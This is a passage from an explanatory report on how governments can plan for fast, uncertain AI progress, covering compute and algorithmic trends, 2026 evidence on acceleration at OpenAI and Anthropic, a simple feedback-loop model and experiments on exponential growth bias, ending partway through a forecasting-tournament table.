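# Planning for extreme disruption from exponential growth in computing power and algorithms

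## Exponential growth, deep uncertainty and the planner's problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in large part because two of its inputs have grown exponentially. One is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The other is the quality of developers' methods, which lets a given amount of compute produce a better system each year. People who have to prepare for the consequences, especially in governments, can need years to pass a law, train a crisis staff or change a country's encryption, and an exponential trend is hard to predict that far ahead. Planners in other fields, including flood defence and the military, have faced versions of this problem, and some of the planning methods now proposed for AI come from those fields.

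### Compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's inputs. Developers have linked more chips together, trained for longer and bought better chips, but most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly fivefold annual growth. Five more years at that pace would make training runs some 3,000 times as large as today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment published by the British government, projects the same increase for 2030 if the trend holds.

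The growth in training compute may not continue at its current rate. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their limit around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. The top laboratories have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI points out that once those laboratories hold a much larger share of the total, chip production will limit how fast they can add more.

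Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same result for less compute, or a better result for the same compute. Its gains multiply with those from added compute. Suppose a developer buys ten times as much compute and also finds methods that need only a third as much compute for any given result. The developer can then train a model that would have taken thirty times the original compute under the old methods. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

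The rate at which methods improve is much harder to measure than the number of chips running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability, has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no gain to fiftyfold depending on which family of models supplies the data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and adds that his guess could easily change. If compute also grows fivefold a year, Ho's range implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year. Over three years at a steady rate, that is a thousandfold increase at the low end and a more than 15-million-fold increase at the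 high end.

Even the multiplication is an approximation, because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. The paper projected these results to the compute budgets of 2023, where the change from LSTM to Transformer made up 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from applying a few old ideas at larger scales, in which case a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Ho gives the finding a good deal of weight but notes that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and suspects that better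 training data explains much of the progress credited to algorithms.

### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, d, is the time in which it doubles, and as long as d stays constant,

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the amount at the start and N(t) the amount after time t. Fivefold growth a year, for instance, is a doubling time of 5.2 months.

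A quantity that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years and grows 512-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles only about 5.1 times and grows about 35-fold. A forecaster who assumes seven months when the true doubling time is four is off by a factor of less than two on the doubling time, but underestimates the outcome after three years by a factor of more than fourteen. This factor grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

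| Time elapsed | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 4-month doubling time | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | 14.5 |
| 5 years | 380 times | 32,768 times | 86 |

Both doubling times are plausible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the change comes from METR enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which lowered the estimate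 for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

If the length of task that AI models can manage starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it will reach 35 hours, about a working week, after three years. Doubling every four months would bring it to 512 hours, or three months of full-time work, and doubling every 89 days to around 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Better data will not quickly settle which rate is right. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the evidence is weakest for the most capable models.

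Uncertainty about the growth rate affects forecasts of when a capability will reach a given level less than forecasts of what level it will reach by a given date. Suppose that serious trouble begins when some capability reaches 100 times its present level, which takes 6.6 doublings. That would happen in a little over two years at the faster rate and in nearly four at the slower. The difference can still be decisive for a planner, because every measure has a lead time between the decision to adopt it and having it in place. A measure with a lead time of three years would be ready about ten months early in the slow case and about nine months late in the fast one.

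All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, an effect called the AI research feedback loop, the doubling time shrinks. Some measurements from 2026 show progress already accelerating.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer with a million drivers does not know which of them will crash, but its records give a good idea of how many will. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Most planning for advanced AI faces deep uncertainty instead. The standard definition of this term goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research organisation RAND. Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or those with a say in the decision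 cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the main driving forces, the probabilities to assign to its variables, or the value to put on the possible outcomes.

AI meets all of these criteria. The sharpest dispute over models is about the feedback loop. Epoch AI's Ho explains that in the model analysts usually apply to it, the result depends on how much extra software progress a given increase in research effort yields. If that return is greater than 1, AI systems that do most AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates sharply. If it is less than 1, the loop dies out. Published estimates of the return include values both above and below 1.

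The probabilities are no more certain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of attempts to date the arrival of human-level AI, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that can sound similar. On values, Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently, since one may care more about security and the other about innovation.

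Planners still know a fair amount about the inputs to AI development, but much less about what those inputs will produce and when. The same review rates trends in compute as a highly robust signal and predictions of a specific year as a weak one.

### Predict, then act, or monitor and adapt

In the usual "predict, then act" approach, planners forecast the future and choose the policy that does best if the forecast is right. This works well for many purposes. A town deciding how many primary schools to build, for example, can count the children already born. The method is fragile under deep uncertainty because, as Lempert and colleagues warn, a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when events surprise the planners.

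Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments still generally prepare for AI by ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for the ones at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread a disease without showing symptoms, and they proved ineffective against COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

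The alternative is to monitor and adapt. A planner begins with robust actions, which perform acceptably across many different futures even if they are best in none. The planner then works out which observations would show that the plan's assumptions have failed, watches for them, and prepares the next actions in advance. For example, a government might draft emergency powers and train people to evaluate AI systems now, then bring the powers before parliament only if the evaluators found a particular danger. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes a family of such methods, including robust decision making, in which analysts use computers to test a policy against a very large number of futures.

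Fast growth strains this approach as well. If a prepared measure takes a year to put in place, a quantity that doubles every seven months will more than triple in that time, and one that doubles every four months will grow eightfold. To be ready in time, the planner has to start when the quantity is at about 30 per cent of the dangerous level in the first case, and at an eighth of it in the second. Choosing between those starting points requires a prediction of the growth rate, so monitoring makes the planner less dependent on forecasts but still not independent of them. The approach also faces a political difficulty. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, such as professional examinations, and that no single one of these led to a dramatic change in policy. They are therefore wary of tripwires that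 trigger a response automatically.

### Why an unlikely extreme can deserve a plan

A wide search turns up some futures that are both extreme and improbable. The usual argument for planning for them is based on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. In an invented example, a moderate disruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would cost $2 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. An extreme disruption has a 1 per cent chance and would cost $1,000 billion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If a $200 million plan would reduce the damage from the extreme disruption by a twentieth, or $50 billion, the plan's expected benefit is 1 per cent of $50 billion. That is $500 million, two and a half times the plan's cost.

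Under deep uncertainty nobody knows that the probability is 1 per cent. But the planner can calculate how likely the event must be for the plan to justify its cost. Here that probability is $200 million divided by $50 billion, or 1 in 250, and people who cannot agree on a probability may well agree that it is higher than that. Military planners reason in much this way. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a conflict over Taiwan and an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which call for thorough plans even if they seem unlikely.

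This reasoning can justify preparing for anything. If the loss were a thousand times greater, a probability of 1 in 250,000 would be enough. No evidence could rule out a chance that small, and there is no limit to the size of the catastrophe someone might describe. Sarma and colleagues, who set out the case for early preparation, accept that this reasoning can support almost any level of precautionary spending. They also list drawbacks that it tends to hide: money diverted from present problems, rules that favour large firms over new ones, and research that nobody pursued.

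The objection is sound against spending large sums on remote dangers, but weaker against planning itself. The calculation depends on how much of the loss a measure would prevent, and for the most outlandish catastrophes that share is close to zero or unknown. Drafting and rehearsing a plan costs little compared with most of the measures it might contain. Expensive measures need a better defence than one frightening scenario. The best available defence is that they would also be useful in many other futures, which is roughly what Sarma and colleagues conclude.

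Of the nine cases that follow, the 2026 evidence that AI progress is speeding up and a set of experiments on how people forecast fast growth show why foresight fails. The other seven each represent a different way of planning: the UK government's AI scenarios, RAND's crisis exercises, a pilot in planning for government capabilities, the triggers in London's Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan, the deadlines for moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, AI companies' if-then commitments, and *AI 2040*, which sets out a single future in detail. The flood plan and the encryption deadlines come from outside AI.

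## The 2026 evidence that AI progress is speeding up

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that AI companies rarely share, and METR published the results of eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic, another leading developer. Both show progress getting faster. If the AI research feedback loop has begun, doubling times may keep shrinking. But the measurements are also consistent with a speedup that soon ends, or with a faster pace that holds steady, and a government preparing for 2029 would plan differently for each of these three cases.

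### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after this stage. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 50 per cent contributes 0.69 to the average and one given 90 per cent contributes 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

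OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it.

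Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown instead. In these formulas, loss is a fixed floor plus a remainder that shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. If the remainder is 0.40 and steady growth in compute removes a tenth of what is left each year, loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. To make the line steeper, OpenAI must have used much more compute than the old trend implied, found much better methods, or both.

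The chart cannot show which, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He also points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the average even if the model predicts no better. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

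### Capability indices and time horizon

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results such as working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses this gap in response to OpenAI's suggestion that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. The gap can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

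Capability indices cover all of training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so analysts can compare models that have no tests in common. Like IQ points, ECI points have no natural size, so "twice as fast" means only twice as many points a year.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced that month, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. Scores on the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML V2 that allows five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line throughout, possibly because recent reinforcement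 learning has not focused on work under such restrictions. Two straight lines fitted the other three measures best, so this evidence suggests that progress sped up once, in 2024, but does not show that it keeps accelerating.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's fourth-quarter update, covers public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these are "getting harder to measure". It uses a different index from ECI, called MCI, but neither index shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data in 2026. On 5 December METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a capability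 test lets the model write thousands of tokens and build on them. A model could therefore become much better at single predictions but gain less than its predecessors from writing at length, and its overall score would stay on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

METR can say little more about the strongest models of late 2026 than that their time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) is above 16 hours, because its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because an error as large as the spread between individual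 people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured 16 hours could then be 7 hours or 37. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals about five months of progress, so it matters less to a planner than an error in the trend. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones.

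### Inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or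 that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can do little to check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

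By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

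The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links the remark to faster launches as well as to capability. The two statements are compatible, because a company can release models more often while its index climbs at the old rate, and AI assistance may be keeping the index on trend as further gains become harder to find. Still, heavy use of AI in programming evidently does not guarantee measurable acceleration.

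### Competing explanations

The case that AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic rests partly on timing, since AI took over much of the programming during the same period, and partly on METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In July, METR (2026) gathered the available estimates of the gain in productivity. Staff surveys put it at around twofold in one case and fourfold in another, and Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code. METR gave these figures little weight, because people judge their own productivity poorly and more code does not necessarily mean more research. A summary in METR's *Notes* includes a more generous reading by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive.

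Hiring may also have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. dprkay also offers another fit to METR's chart, with a jump in ability when Anthropic's large Mythos model appeared and a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep from then on. It is hard to tell from the data whether this fit or METR's is right. A jump happens only once, so anyone who mistakes part of it for a steeper slope will overestimate future growth.

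gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's loss data reflect delayed gains that arrived together. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and released the accumulated progress at once, with plenty of spare compute for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that time, code-named Spud, in similar terms. The old rate of improvement was low because pretraining had stalled, so it is a poor guide to how much progress was waiting. This weakens an apparent objection to the hypothesis, that nine months at the new rate lower log-perplexity by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. gw offers the account as the hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true. If it is right, the curve should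 flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

Reinforcement learning could explain the trend at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by splitting ECI scores by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not. Each company may instead have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at a different time. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation.

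An industry's total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's does, when a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd shows this for AI in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

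Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain faster gains at Anthropic, so a sceptic needs both explanations. AI assistance could in principle explain both observations, but this favours it only modestly, because the two separate explanations are quite ordinary.

The last possibility is that the trend is part of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. In the simplest version the growth rate is

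k · (1 − N/K)

where N is the present level, K the ceiling and k the growth rate far below the ceiling. When N has reached a tenth of K, growth is only 10 per cent slower than a true exponential. A doubling time of 4 months will have lengthened to about 4.4, which is roughly as much as ErnestScribbler's results moved with the choice of method. The data could thus look exponential even with only a tenfold rise left. A single S-curve never accelerates, so it cannot explain the faster pace of 2026. Several in succession can, if each new method (larger pretraining runs, then reinforcement learning) starts its own curve. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes so large a share of training compute that it may not be able to double again.

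### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose that AI is doing at least part of the speeding up. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on a race between two effects: better software supplies more research effort, and further improvements become harder to find. A simple model holds the amount of compute fixed and lets A stand for the level of software, meaning how much the developer's methods get out of that compute. With research effort E,

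growth rate of A = c · E^r / A

where c is a constant. The A at the bottom makes progress harder as software improves. To keep growth steady while A doubles r times, a developer must double E once, so r is the number of software doublings gained per doubling of research effort.

Once AI does all the research, effort grows with the software. If new methods make AI researchers twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Replacing E with A gives

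growth rate of A ∝ A^(r−1)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |

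Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.3, the model implies that infinitely many more doublings would follow within another four months. This is physically impossible, so r must fall at some point, but the model can't be used to predict when. The results also depend on the model's exact form. If progress depends on total accumulated effort, a common alternative, each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take 32 months at r = 1.3 and almost 27 years at r = 0.7. In both versions, successive doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

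Nobody has measured r precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1. Researchers can estimate it from historical data by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. Anson Ho's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to fiftyfold a year, or 1 to 5.6 doublings. If research effort had grown by a hypothetical two doublings a year, r would be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.8. Research effort is also hard to measure because it includes experiments as well as people.

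### Compute bottlenecks

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. If an AI company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting for results. Suppose that doubling research labour in the model, without adding compute for experiments, multiplies total effort by only 2^0.7, an increase of 62 per cent. An r of 1.3 then falls to an effective 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91. Because this is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and ten doublings take nearly seven years instead of 28 months.

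In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the Anthropic assessment to examine each link in the loop. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort despite limited compute, and that effort has to produce still more capable AI. Davidson now thinks gains in capability increase the supply of labour much more than he had expected, because the supply grew quickly at Anthropic during what amounted to about two years of ordinary progress on the index. He also thinks research effort yields somewhat more progress than he had believed.

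His view of the compute bottleneck changed only slightly. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. He finds it more plausible that limited compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the doubling does not test that view. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Some methods may also show their value only in larger training runs, as the Transformer did, and developers would miss those gains if compute were fixed.

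Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably nearer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards is somewhat more likely but "far from inevitable". These are separate questions because, even at r below 1, automation could make progress much faster for a time before it slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same assessment, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the trend will continue through the range where there is the least evidence for it.

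### What a planner can take from the data

The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker, and nobody has shown that the pace will keep rising. To show what this means for planning, this table uses the pace before October 2025 as its unit and assumes that progress is now twice as fast. The rates are invented, but each is a plausible continuation.

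| If the main cause is | Pace over the next three years | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| An S-curve near its ceiling | Halves each year | 2.5 |
| Delayed gains, now used up | Returns to the old pace | 3 |
| A lasting one-off gain from reinforcement learning | Stays at double | 6 |
| AI research feedback loop | Doubles each year | 20 |

The data are quite useful over a short period. A measure that takes a year to put in place should be able to cope with about two years of progress at the old pace, because METR's best estimate is that Anthropic has just made that much in a year. For a measure that takes three years, the range is eightfold, and planning for the middle of it would be a mistake. Each case should be worked out separately, also because people are poor at judging fast growth by intuition.

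Waiting for better data will narrow the range only slowly. In the feedback model, software doubles 1.8 times in the first year at r = 0.7 and 2.3 times at r = 1.3, a difference well within the uncertainty of present measurements. Some observations would help sooner. If OpenAI's loss falls more slowly in 2027, that would support the idea of a backlog. Publishing the compute behind each model would allow a fairer test. If DeepMind's index starts rising faster without extra compute, that would strengthen the case for feedback.

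Companies hold most of this information, and even privileged access to it may not settle whether AI progress is speeding up. After seeing Anthropic's private data, METR could say only that it was "plausible" that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If a government waits for clear evidence of acceleration before starting measures that take a long time, that evidence could arrive after the models do.

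## Experiments and tournaments on how well people foresee fast growth

A planner who knows exactly how fast something is growing can still badly misjudge where it will end up. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in a study of its legal implications, describe extensive, consistent evidence of it in many populations and on matters from loans to pandemics. Most of that evidence comes from people with no special skill in forecasting, but governments can consult specialists and practised forecasters. A tournament in 2022 and a survey for 2025 tested how well such people foresaw progress in AI.

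### Guessing where growth will lead

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary epidemic. One group learned that a country had 974 cases, growing by 26 per cent a day. They had to estimate, by intuition and without a calculator, how many cases there would be in 30 days. The right answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000, and 90 per cent of the group guessed too low.

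This is not quite straight-line thinking. Someone who added 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day would arrive at about 8,600. The median student allowed for some compounding, but far too little. Wagenaar and Sagaria, two psychologists who studied the bias in 1975, described beliefs of this kind with the formula

b(t) = α · κ · (1 + ρ)^(βt)

where b(t) is what the person expects after time t, κ is the starting amount and ρ the growth rate. The other two numbers describe the person, and both equal 1 for someone who judges correctly. A β below 1 has the same effect as a longer doubling time. At β = 0.5, a quantity that doubles every three days seems to double every six. If α is 1, the median Swiss answer implies a β of about 0.39, as if the epidemic doubled every 7.6 days instead of every three.

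The 1975 experiments suggested a much stronger bias. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a later experiment, reports that β in the 1975 work was typically below 0.2. At that value, the Swiss students would have answered less than 4,000 for an epidemic growing by 26 per cent a day. They did better than that, and better still when the epidemic grew by 9 per cent a day. In that case the true figure was about 13,000 and the median answer was 5,000, which implies a β of 0.63. The direction of the error is well established, but its size varies too much with the task for any standard multiplier to correct an intuitive forecast.

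People also misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers and colleagues, 2020), Americans estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. The average guess rose almost in a straight line, and was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7 per cent.

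The most worrying result for planners may be that people underestimate the benefit of slowing growth. Schonger and Sele asked students how many infections a country would avoid if hand-washing and social distancing cut daily growth from 26 to 9 per cent. The answer is about 985,000, nearly all the infections that would otherwise occur. Most students guessed far too low, and the error was larger than their answers to the two separate growth questions would suggest. People who make this mistake will undervalue any measure whose main benefit is a lower growth rate.

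### What reduces the error

People underestimate fast growth much less when they are told the doubling time. Schonger and Sele told a second group that cases doubled every three days, which is the same as growth of 26 per cent a day. The median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000, and the share who guessed too low fell from 90 to 67 per cent. The median was still a fourfold underestimate, because it corresponds to eight doublings and thirty days contain ten. When growth was slower, with a doubling time of eight days, stating the doubling time nearly removed the bias, and the median was 15,000 against a true figure of 13,000.

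Working through the growth in stages also helps. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues gave some participants extra arithmetical steps on the way to the final number. Those participants showed less bias and supported social distancing more than the control group did. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a falling series instead of a rising one. One can describe algorithmic progress this way, as a fall in the compute needed for a given result.

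Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. An experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, summarised in the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, found that people made more mistakes when describing graphs on this scale, but that the ordinary scale misled them when they predicted future growth. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. Many charts of AI progress use logarithmic scales, so officials who read them may need such a lesson.

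Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it. Schonger and Sele ran their experiment in March 2020, when newspapers were full of warnings about exponential growth, and at the end they asked the students how others had probably done. In the group that received growth rates, 83 per cent believed that most participants had guessed too low, as did 91 per cent of the group that received doubling times. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, separates arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it cannot. An analyst with a spreadsheet will compute ten doublings correctly, but must first recognise that the quantity doubles.

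### Unwelcome conclusions about AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner looked for exponential growth bias in judgements about AI, along with motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. They ran two experiments with several hundred people in the United States, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024). They asked participants about relations between people and AI decades from now. For one question, participants had to imagine that AIs had equalled human intelligence in 20 years' time and say how positive they felt about it.

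Participants tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, which Meikle and Bonner attributed to exponential growth bias. Participants also rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which poor arithmetic would not explain. Meikle's explanation is that most people do not want to live in a world where AI is smarter than they are.

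A participant could predict very fast growth in computing and still have decent reasons to doubt that machines will overtake people. In the Swiss epidemic, the starting number and the growth rate determine the answer, but no agreed formula turns growth in computing into a date for that event. Nobody can yet check a belief about the world in 20 years, either. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people resist such conclusions than that they are wrong to resist them.

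The university's article also accidentally shows how hard these numbers are to judge. It gives the value of a penny after 64 doublings as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field, such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

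Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
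| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

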